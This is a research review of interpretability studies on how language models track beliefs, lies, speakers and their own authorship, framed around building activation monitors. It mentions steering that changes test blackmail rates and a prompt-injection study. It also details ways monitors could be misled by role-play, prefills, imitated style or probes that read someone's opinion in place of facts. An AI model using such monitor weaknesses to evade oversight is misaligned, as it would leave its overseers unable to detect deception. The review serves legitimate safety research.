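Other CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his, so Bob also believes that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case, in which the model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as the address and another goes to the question as the pointer. The payload lets the model take Carla's action into account when it works out what Bob believes.

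To test this, they paired stories in which Bob can see Carla with stories in which he can't. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence from the first kind of story into the second changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither copy worked alone, presumably because the pointer belonged to one story and the address to the other. Copying both sets together worked at every layer from 10 on.

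The payload's contents are less certain. When Prakash and colleagues stopped information in the earlier sentences from reaching the visibility sentence, the effect weakened, and they speculate that the payload is Carla's character number. Two-character stories can't settle this, because each character has only one other person to see. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, the three models still answered well when nobody could see anyone else, and interventions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same two lookbacks. But none of the models consistently answered correctly when the text said who could see whom.

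### What the stories leave out

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models on CausalToM and studied the only three that were right more than 80% of the time both with and without visibility sentences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models they left out, scored 72% without these sentences and 31% with them. The interventions also used only stories for which the model had answered correctly. The results therefore show how a model succeeds, but provide little evidence about what happens when it assigns a belief to the wrong person.

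Characters in the CausalToM stories also never hold false beliefs, since each one either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. The lookbacks therefore separate knowledge from ignorance, but Sally's case requires separating a false belief from the truth. BigToM includes false beliefs, but its stories can't be changed as cleanly, and Prakash and colleagues call their BigToM results preliminary.

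Sahin and colleagues studied false beliefs directly, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. They compared such stories with two tasks in which a photograph or a copied list, rather than someone's belief, preserves outdated information. In the first, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. In the second, a short Python program copies a list and then changes the original.

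Sahin and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time between matched prompts. Heads around layers 29 to 35 affected whether the model used the old value or the current one, and later heads retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads did this for beliefs, photographs and code. The sizes of their effects on beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those on photographs and 0.87 with those on code. When the researchers steered 22 of these heads during questions about beliefs, a direction computed from photographs shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities), compared with 20.9 for a direction computed from beliefs and 15.6 for one from code. Transfer to the other two tasks was weaker. On photographs, for example, the direction from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the direction from photographs.

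These heads seem to mark only that a value is out of date, not whose belief it is. In a story where only Alice missed the move, that mark is enough to identify her belief. But if Alice missed one move and Bob missed two, both of their beliefs would be out of date, and the mark alone could not distinguish them. Sahin and colleagues did not test such stories. The character numbers in the lookback account could distinguish the two beliefs, and Sahin and colleagues suggest that both findings may be parts of one process. They also note that their results don't rule out other parts of the network that handle only beliefs.

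### Beliefs that the text states

Characters in these experiments get their beliefs from what they see and do, but texts often state a belief directly. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compares the two cases. One text states that Anna believes the cup is blue. In another, the model must infer a character's belief from which of two painters the character saw. The researchers searched for a small part of the activations that, when copied from another text, changed the colour the model named as the character's belief.

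A part of the model identified using stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa. In models without chat training, each part had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other kind of belief. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, changing which painter the character saw changed 99% of inferred beliefs, while adding a sentence about what the character saw changed none of the stated ones. The model thus seems to reach the same representation either by copying a stated belief or by inferring one.

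This representation holds the colour but does not determine whether it is what Anna believes or what is true. When the text said that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, the part that controlled answers about her belief controlled answers about reality almost as well. A different part, at the end of the question, selected between the two. Steele and colleagues call it a router. When they copied the router for beliefs from a text about another object in another colour, the answer changed from the cup's true colour to the colour Anna believes it is, and never to the colour in the other text. As in the "beer" test, the copied activation changed which information the model retrieved but did not supply that information itself. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to 0%.

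In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that a part of the activations trained to control one context, such as a hypothetical, also controlled others, including beliefs, paintings and the past. Sharing a mechanism makes sense as an efficient design, but it weakens the case that models have a dedicated representation of beliefs. In the main tests of both papers, each text had only one believer, so a mechanism that selects "what someone believes" over "what is true" would pass them without distinguishing Anna's belief from Ben's.

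### Longer stories and beliefs about beliefs

Models do worse when more happens in a story. Sahin and colleagues cite the ExploreToM test, which uses program-generated stories about characters who enter, leave, talk and move objects. On stories selected to be difficult, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) also generated stories by program, and found that most models tracked the world better than what characters think. Models may do worse on eventful stories partly because ordering IDs are a positional mechanism, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found to be unreliable in the middle of long lists.

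*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on stories with deception, misreports and secret observation. The questions had up to five layers, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. Such a question is easier if all three watched together as someone moved the cake, because the answer follows from that single event. Every question in *Beyond Belief Nesting* required a different event for each layer, compared with only 2.5% of the four-layer questions in an earlier test, Hi-ToM.

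| Model, without extended reasoning | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

The four models did better with extended reasoning turned on, averaging 60.5% on four-layer questions about the prose versions of the stories. Offering seven answer options raised Claude Opus 5.5's overall score on the prose stories from 34% to 92%, but hardly improved GPT-6 Sol's. People find the questions hard too. Twenty participants, who could not reread the stories, got 58% of the one-layer questions right and 7% of the four-layer ones.

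You et al. studied how Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B answer questions about layered beliefs, such as the two-layer question of what Marta thinks Joel believes. They blocked attention to one paragraph of the story at a time. When an answer was right, blocking the paragraph that settled the question cut that answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000 on average. But on four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were the right answers to a question with fewer layers. These wrong answers usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the shorter question, and hardly at all on the one that settled the full question. On two-layer questions, most errors gave the belief of the last person named, which in the example would be what Joel believes.

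You and colleagues also copied the activations of single names between questions that differed in one person. Each name's information reached the last token directly, without passing through the other names. This suggests that the model may not build up the nested belief one person at a time, although they don't rule out that it represents the nesting somewhere. When they had the models write down who saw or heard what and let an ordinary program work out the answer, the average score with extended reasoning rose from 60.5% to 83.2% on the four-layer questions.

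### What a lie would require

Suppose Bob filled the cup with coffee and then told Carla, who hadn't seen him do it, that it holds tea. To follow "Bob says the cup holds tea, but he is lying", a model has to distinguish between what the cup holds, what Bob says it holds and what Bob believes it holds.

| What the model has to represent | Drink |
|---|---|
| What is in the cup | Coffee |
| What Bob believes | Coffee |
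| What Bob said | Tea |
| What Carla believes, if she trusts Bob | Tea |
| What Bob wants Carla to believe | Tea |

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) gives a standard definition of informing in terms of what the speaker and hearer each believe. When speaker *p* informs hearer *q* of statement σ, honesty requires that *p* believe σ (written *B*ₚσ), and the intended effect is that *q* believe it too (*B*_qσ). A liar doesn't believe σ but tries to make *q* believe it.

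The addresses in the lookback account contain a character and a container, but not how the character relates to the drink. "Coffee" and "tea" would both have the address "Bob, cup", coffee because Bob believes it is in the cup and tea because he said it was. A pointer for Bob and the cup would match both, so the model would need a further marker for believing or saying, which CausalToM never requires. The sentence about the lie is even harder to handle without the earlier part of the story, because it then implies only that Bob believes the cup does not hold tea. The text would contain no word for what he thinks is in the cup, whereas every answer in CausalToM except "unknown" is a word from the story.

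A router could supply the missing marker if it treated "Bob says" and "Bob believes" differently, but the existing evidence suggests that models represent them similarly. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues trained probes to recognise which kind of context a value belonged to, and sorted the contexts into classes, placing belief and reported speech in the same one. Probes transferred much better within classes (0.89 to 0.92) than between them (0.53 to 0.76). This similarity is harmless when people say what they believe, but a model that relied on it would treat a liar's claims as the liar's beliefs. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two such contexts can be separated.

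*TactfulToM* (2025), a test about white lies, has separate questions about whether a statement was true, what the liar believes and what the liar thinks the other person believes. Tests like this can show whether a model answers such questions correctly, but not how it keeps the answers apart. The closest causal evidence comes from Steele and colleagues, who used three colours in texts about deception so that a character's own belief differed from a belief about someone else's belief. In Qwen2.5-14B, the only model in which this test worked, each of the two beliefs had its own router. This result does not show whether the model also separates what a liar believes from what the liar says.

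## Whether a character's belief can be read apart from the facts of the story

To recognise a lying or mistaken character, a monitor would need to read from a model's activations both what is true in the story and what the character believes. The lookback and router experiments showed how a model answers a question about a belief, but they did so by copying activations from a second, carefully matched text. A monitor has only the text the model is processing, so it would more likely use a probe.

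### Two labels for one statement

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained such probes on stories from BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in another. The researchers put a statement about the pitcher after each version and gave it two labels. The protagonist label records whether Noor believes the statement. The oracle label records whether the statement is true in the story, given everything the reader was told.

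| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | True | True |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | False | False |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | False | True |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | True | False |

They ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe on each head for each label. Probes for the oracle label were accurate on many heads throughout the network, except in the first layers. Probes for the protagonist label did no better than guessing on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers. On some middle-layer heads, a single probe could also predict both labels at once, sorting the texts into the four rows of the table.

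The protagonist label is harder for a linear probe to read than the oracle label. The oracle label depends only on which milk the statement names, whereas the protagonist label also depends on whether Noor saw the swap. Noor takes the statement to be true if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. If a head stored whether the statement is true separately from whether she saw the swap, a linear probe could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that some heads already combine the two facts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the figure comes from the best of about a thousand heads, and a few would score well by luck.

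### Steering towards the character's belief

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the model's answers. While the model answered multiple-choice questions about what the protagonist believes, they added a direction to the activations of the heads with the most accurate probes. The most effective direction came from the probe for both labels and pointed towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle".

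| Model and steering | Accuracy when the protagonist is right | Accuracy when the protagonist is mistaken | Both versions of a story answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B, towards "true for the protagonist" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, away from "true for the oracle" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
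| Mistral-7B, towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The steering raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 0.33 to 0.66 but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 0.95 to 0.85. Part of that loss came from replies that named neither option. The rest makes sense because the direction pushes the model to treat the protagonist as mistaken whether or not she is.

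The last column helps distinguish better belief tracking from a change in bias. A model that always answered as if the protagonist were mistaken would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong, so it would never get both versions of a story right. Mistral's score rose from 0.31 to 0.58, which a change in bias alone can't explain. DeepSeek's score barely changed, so in that model the steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

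Steering away from the oracle's belief helped, but steering towards the protagonist's belief alone did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the story's facts is strong enough to mask the signal for the character's belief. Steele and colleagues' work on routers is consistent with this. When a question named no perspective, as in "The cup is", models gave the true colour in 75% to 100% of cases.

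The direction also helped on other questions, with a similar trade-off. When Zhu and colleagues used it on questions about what a mistaken protagonist would do next, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.40. On questions about inferring a false belief from the protagonist's action, it rose from 0.22 to 0.38, but accuracy on the matching true-belief questions fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

### Wording, model size and training

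Zhu and colleagues studied two models of the same size, both trained to follow instructions. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, using the residual stream instead of single heads. Oracle probes worked almost everywhere, reaching 95% accuracy even on the smallest model (70 million parameters) and generally doing well from the first layers on.

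Probes for the protagonist's belief became accurate only in the middle layers, and their accuracy depended much more on the model. It reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which is similar in size but was trained on about a seventh as much text. Further training for chat raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points on Llama-2-7B but made little difference on the largest model, Llama-2-70B. Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance. This supports the Llama results, but the Pythia scores were too low for the comparison to mean much.

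The protagonist probes also became less accurate when the researchers made small changes to the text by adding ten random tokens or a second statement from another story. Accuracy didn't improve when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which should have removed an ambiguity. The only change that improved accuracy was telling the model what the protagonist believed at the start. The oracle probes stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher throughout. A monitor that compares the two signals would therefore make most of its mistakes about the character's belief, and long, untidy chats contain far more distracting text than the ten tokens added here.

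Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, using the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. For Llama-2-13B-chat, this raised accuracy from 56% to 94% when the protagonist was mistaken and from 84% to 97% when she was right. Unlike the steering by Zhu and colleagues, it did not lower accuracy on true beliefs. But because it also helped when the protagonist was right, this steering may partly push the model towards correct answers in general, rather than specifically towards another person's perspective.

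*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video. Its 1,296 clips show two figures moving around a three-room grid, where a closed door blocks a figure's view. Probes could accurately read the protagonist's belief from many heads in LLaVA-Next-Video, from the middle layers to the last ones, but from only a small group of heads in Mistral. Li and colleagues attribute the wide spread to how simple the grid is.

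The study's labels also differ from the earlier ones. A "correct" example had to combine the right belief with a video from the right point of view, and an example could be "incorrect" because either was wrong. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting whose view the video showed. The study is good evidence that such models represent points of view, but it only loosely replicates the result on beliefs.

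### Whose belief the oracle label records

Zhu and colleagues describe the oracle probes as reading the model's "own belief status", hence the "self" in their title. But the oracle label records what is true in the story. Because Noor is fictional, the model's only information about her pitcher comes from the story, so stories like hers can't show whether a probe reads the facts of the story or something the model treats as true in general. The easy success of the smallest Pythia model is another reason for caution. In Noor's story, the milk named last is also the milk in the pitcher, so a network could get the oracle label right just by matching words.

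To separate the two, a story has to contradict what the model learned in training. Suppose a story is set in a world where wood sinks in water and iron floats. Noor, who knows this, drops a wooden block into a covered tank. In some versions, a coworker then swaps the block for an iron one. Each version ends with the statement "The block is at the bottom of the tank."

| What happens | Noor takes it to be true | True in the story | True by real physics |
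|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody swaps the block | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noor sees the swap | No | No | Yes |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | Yes | No | Yes |

Researchers could train an oracle probe on ordinary stories like BigToM's, where the last two columns always agree, and then apply it to the stories in the table. If its outputs matched the third column, it would be reading the facts of the story. If they matched the last, it would be reading something that the story had not overwritten, though this might be only an association between iron and sinking. The version without a swap is the simplest case, because Noor and the narrator agree and only the model's training conflicts with them.

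The test would also need to check that the model treats the story's physics as true within the story. Steele and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models stop relying on world knowledge largely in response to surface wording.

The evidence on routers makes it more likely that an oracle probe reads the facts of the story. In the texts used in the router experiments, a phrase such as "in reality" introduced the true colour of a cup, and the model could not have had a prior opinion about that colour. Steele and colleagues found that the routers for reality and belief were separate, since using either one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect. They therefore treat reality as one perspective that a question can select, like the character's, rather than as a fixed measure of truth. On this view, the oracle label is closer to the narrator's perspective than to the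 model's.

When a text attributes a false claim to someone, models can still answer correctly about the actual world. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) replaced 3,462 facts with false claims and phrased each claim in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it then accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Averaged over 18 models, "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive phrasings, as were counterfactuals. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were persuaded less often.

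The word "self" requires this separation between what a person in the text thinks and what the model affirms about the world. But Du and colleagues measured only answers, so their results don't show whether an oracle probe would match those answers or the text.

A probe for the model's own belief would also have to do more than be accurate on one set of stories. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested probes against four criteria from Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein. The probe should track the truth, the model should use what the probe reads, the probe's outputs should be consistent with each other, and the same direction should work across subjects. Large models did well on the first two, but consistency was only moderate. The BigToM probes address the first criterion within a story and, through steering, the second. They don't settle what would count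 as the model's belief outside any story. One candidate is what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

### When a search for knowledge finds an opinion

All these probes needed labels, and the labels determined whose perspective the probe read. Researchers would prefer to do without them, because nobody has labels for what a model knows, and some future models may know things that no person does. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, tries to find a model's knowledge by relying on logic alone. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that behave like those of a statement and its negation. For each question it minimises

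loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is 0 when either probability is 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this does not single out knowledge. For any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, with *h* equal to 1 or 0, setting *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes both terms 0. The property could be whether the answer is yes, or equally whether somebody called Alice thinks the answer is yes.

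Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice, using a probe meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. On activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the method accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Two simpler methods that also work without labels did the same. An ordinary probe trained on labelled reviews predicted the sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice stated her view repeatedly and emphatically.

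Here the character's opinion masked the facts, the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found. But the finding is weaker evidence about representations of belief than it may seem because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the text. In another test they put "Banana" or "Shed" at the end at random, and the methods often detected which word had been added instead of the sentiment, even though neither word expressed anyone's opinion.

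The results of a further experiment are harder to explain by word matching. The task was to name the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not include her answer for the text being classified. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies and did relatively well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

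Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Representing what many groups and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge is, so a consistency test can't distinguish such beliefs from knowledge. A direction in the activations may therefore behave exactly like a record of what is true but represent what someone in the text believes.

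### Beliefs of the user and of other people

The competition between belief and fact also appears in models' answers. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In one task, the user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. GPT-4o gave it 98.2% of the time when X was true but only 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. X is a claim about the actual world, so the belief competes with what the model learned in training, not with the facts of a story.

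Models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else, such as "Mary". Those released since GPT-4o in May 2024 acknowledged 95% of such beliefs, compared with 62.6% of the user's false beliefs. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), their accuracy on other people's beliefs was 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones, while for older models the difference was 15.5%. The recent models can thus distinguish a belief from contradicting facts they have learned, and they have difficulty mainly when the belief is the user's.

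Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the reason in ten open-weight models, including several from the newer Qwen 3.5 family. The problem persisted, but its size depended on the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The difference grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

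In 43% of a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true, which was not what the user had asked. When the claim was false, answers that followed such a check were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. Nguyen and Salim tested whether the checking caused the errors by adding an instruction to the prompt that either required or forbade a fact check. On false claims with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy was 48% with no instruction, 37% when the prompt required a check and 81% when it forbade one. Most of the failure therefore comes from a habit of correcting people, which is often what a user needs, rather than an inability to represent what the user believes.

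The same study also weakened the models' attention to the claim while they wrote their answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only slightly, from 83% to 80%. In the other nine models the intervention had small, mixed or no effects.

Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models. Results for those models concern other people's beliefs and vary widely. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used false-belief tasks that require planning and action. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with about 55% for people and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

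## How a model represents who is speaking and which words are its own

When a user writes "I believe the account is frozen", a model has to link "I" to the user. In the assistant's turn, "I" normally means the assistant, but if the assistant is playing a character called Marta, "I" means Marta. To attribute a sentence correctly, a model has to represent whose turn it appears in, who wrote it and which character, if any, is speaking.

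Chat software starts each message with a tag, such as "user" or "assistant", to mark whose turn it is. The model reads this tag as part of the text. The tag doesn't establish who wrote the message, because a user or developer can write words in the assistant's turn (a prefill). It also doesn't establish which character is speaking, because the assistant can speak as a character, such as Marta, for a whole conversation.

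| Text | Whose turn | Who wrote it | Whose voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers a question | Assistant | The model | The assistant |
| The assistant plays Marta | Assistant | The model | Marta |
| A developer prefills the start of an answer | Assistant | The developer | The assistant |
| A user pastes in an old reply from the chatbot | User | The model | The assistant |
| A user tells a story in which Marta speaks | User | The user | Marta |

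A monitor for the assistant's own statements should pick out only the ordinary answer. If it relied on only one of the three facts, it could mistake role-play, a prefill or a pasted reply for the assistant's own statement.

### My anger and your anger

Emotions are a convenient way to study how a model distinguishes speakers, because two people in a dialogue can feel different emotions at the same moment. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who feel each emotion, then computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations and subtracting the average over all the emotions. Steering with some of these vectors changes how often the model misbehaves, for example by blackmailing someone in a test, so it matters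 whose emotion they represent.

To find out, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they then built four vectors, one for each combination of who had the emotion (human or assistant) and whose turn the activations came from.

| | On the human's turn | On the assistant's turn |
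|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The vector for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turn closely matched the one for the human's anger on the human's turn. The two vectors for the anger of whoever was not speaking also matched each other. If the model had a label for the assistant's anger, the vectors for that anger would have been similar on both turns. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles), so a probe for one would hardly respond to the other. But the emotions were arranged in much the same way in both sets, with similar emotions close together.

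The code therefore works like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking. A vector for "the present speaker is angry" doesn't identify the angry person unless one also knows whose turn it is.

Sofroniew and colleagues also replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", both in plain transcripts and in dialogue presented as a story that the assistant tells a user. Both versions gave vectors very similar to the original ones. The story version is more informative about attribution because all of its dialogue is in the assistant's turn, yet the vectors still follow the character who is speaking. If the assistant plays a desperate Marta, the vector for a desperate present speaker should therefore be active, much as it would be if the assistant were voicing its own desperation. The message tags wouldn't distinguish these two cases,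 because both have the same tag. The researchers add that they can't rule out a representation specific to the assistant that their method missed.

### What the two sets of vectors do

The clearest evidence that the model distinguishes the two sets when it writes comes from steering. The researchers gave the model the neutral greeting "Hi, Claude." and added one vector while it replied. With the vector for a frightened present speaker, the model said it didn't know what to do and asked for help. With the vector for a frightened other speaker, it told the user "You're safe." With the vector for an angry other speaker, it apologised. For several other emotions, the replies made little sense. The study gives sample replies to a single greeting instead of success rates, so the results support a difference between the two sets but don't show how reliable it is.

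The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain the present speaker's likely reaction to the other person's emotion. The present-speaker vectors most similar to "the other speaker is angry" are those for sorry, guilty and docile, which are all ways of reacting to anger (cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 means the same direction). A probe built from this vector would therefore partly measure how the present speaker is about to respond. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the pattern might come from their dialogues, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and may have paired emotions that naturally go together.

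In ordinary chats, the active emotion changes between the user's turn and the assistant's. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who finds AI frightening. Activity along the story-based emotion vectors at the end of the user's message hardly correlated (0.11) with activity at the colon after "Assistant", where the reply begins. Activity at the colon predicted the reply's emotions better than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.87 compared with 0.59).

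But activity on a user's turn doesn't always represent what the user feels. In another prompt, the user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the dose in the prompt was raised from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers, even on the user's cheerful words. This activity seems to reflect how alarming the situation is, since nobody in the text is expressing terror. A monitor that assigned every emotion to the person whose turn it was would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified.

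### How attention could keep track of one person

People can stay angry after someone else starts talking, so a model that follows a long conversation needs to track each person's state. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted a probe that could identify a speaker's emotion at every token, including when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. They trained the probe to choose among 15 emotions. On dialogues it had not seen, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance.

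Despite these good scores, the probe activated only weakly on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most contained little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

They suggest that the model may not need a state that stays active. At each position, attention heads compute a key vector, which lets later tokens find the position, and a value vector, which holds the information those tokens retrieve. The model can keep both for the rest of the conversation. Information about Marta's anger could therefore remain available at the words where it came up, and the model could retrieve it the next time she is relevant.

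A small experiment with 16 texts fits this explanation. In each text, one person feels one emotion, a second person feels another, and a later sentence mentions both people again. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was barely active in early layers but became active in later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Prakash and colleagues' lookbacks for beliefs work in a similar way. However, the emotion experiment only measured activations, so it doesn't establish that the model uses the retrieved emotion.

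If this explanation is right, a monitor that reads one token at a time will detect only the emotion that is relevant at that token. To tell whether the assistant has been "desperate" throughout a task, the monitor would have to combine readings from many tokens or track what attention retrieves.

### Who said what in a group

A code that distinguishes the present speaker from the other speaker is also ambiguous when more than two people talk. In a group chat between Marta, Joel and Ann, it could represent that Marta is speaking and that another speaker is angry, but not whether that speaker is Joel or Ann. For that, a model would need something like the binding markers that tie names to properties. All the dialogues in the emotion study had two speakers, and an emotion is also simpler to track than a statement.

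None of these experiments, and none of those on binding or belief, directly tests how a model tracks who said what among several speakers. Researchers could test this by adapting the method that Feng and Steinhardt used for names and countries. For example, Marta might say that an account is frozen, Joel that it is empty, and Ann that it has been closed. Researchers could look for markers that tie each claim to its speaker, then swap Marta's with Joel's. If the model then attributed Marta's claim to Joel and Joel's to Marta, but still answered correctly about Ann, the markers would be part of how it attributes statements. Each speaker should also take several turns, so that the model couldn't succeed just by tracking who spoke first.

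### A direction for "I wrote this"

The style of a text can also mislead a model about its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that probes for a message's role respond more to how the text sounds than to the tag around it. Style also matters for recognising authorship.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a small chat model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. Either the model or a person had written each one, as a summary of an article or a continuation of a given opening. The model was right between 52% (no better than chance) and 66% of the time, depending on the set of texts. The version without chat training scored about 50% on every set. When choosing between two texts, the chat model could also tell its own from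 those of other chatbots, but it mostly lost this ability once the researchers cut the texts to equal length. It was better at recognising text by chatbots in general than its own.

To find a direction for authorship, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts on which the model had correctly accepted its own text and rejected a person's. They averaged the model's activations from just before it answered, and subtracted the average for the human texts from the average for the model's texts. They also removed any part of the resulting vector that merely made answers such as "A", "Yes" or "I" more likely. They then tested the vector in three ways.

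- **Steering the answer.** Adding the vector in layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim a text in essentially every case, whoever had written it. Subtracting it could make the model deny having written the text just as consistently.
- **Removing the vector.** With the vector removed from the activations, the probability that the model claimed a text fell from about 50% to under 30%. Removal had no effect on unrelated questions.
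- **Changing the text's activations.** The researchers added the vector to the tokens of a text and left the position of the answer alone. The model became more likely to claim the text, and in a choice between two texts it could switch to the one they had changed.

The last test matters most because it shows that the vector affects how the model reads a text, not just whether it says "me". But the texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. The vector therefore seems to represent text that sounds like a helpful chatbot, rather than text the model generated. With the vector added, the model even claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits.

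The vector might therefore mark a person's text as the model's own if the person imitates the assistant's tone. If the model plays a cruel character convincingly, the vector might also mark the character's lines as someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test role-play, so this prediction is based on the kinds of text that activate the vector.

### Confidence on the model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a sign of recognition that doesn't require asking the model anything. They measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using entropy:

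*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over every possible next token, and *p* is the probability the model gives it. Entropy is 0 when the model gives one token all the probability and about 0.69 when it splits the probability equally between two. G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts and then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the difference is unlikely to come from one model's writing being easier to predict.

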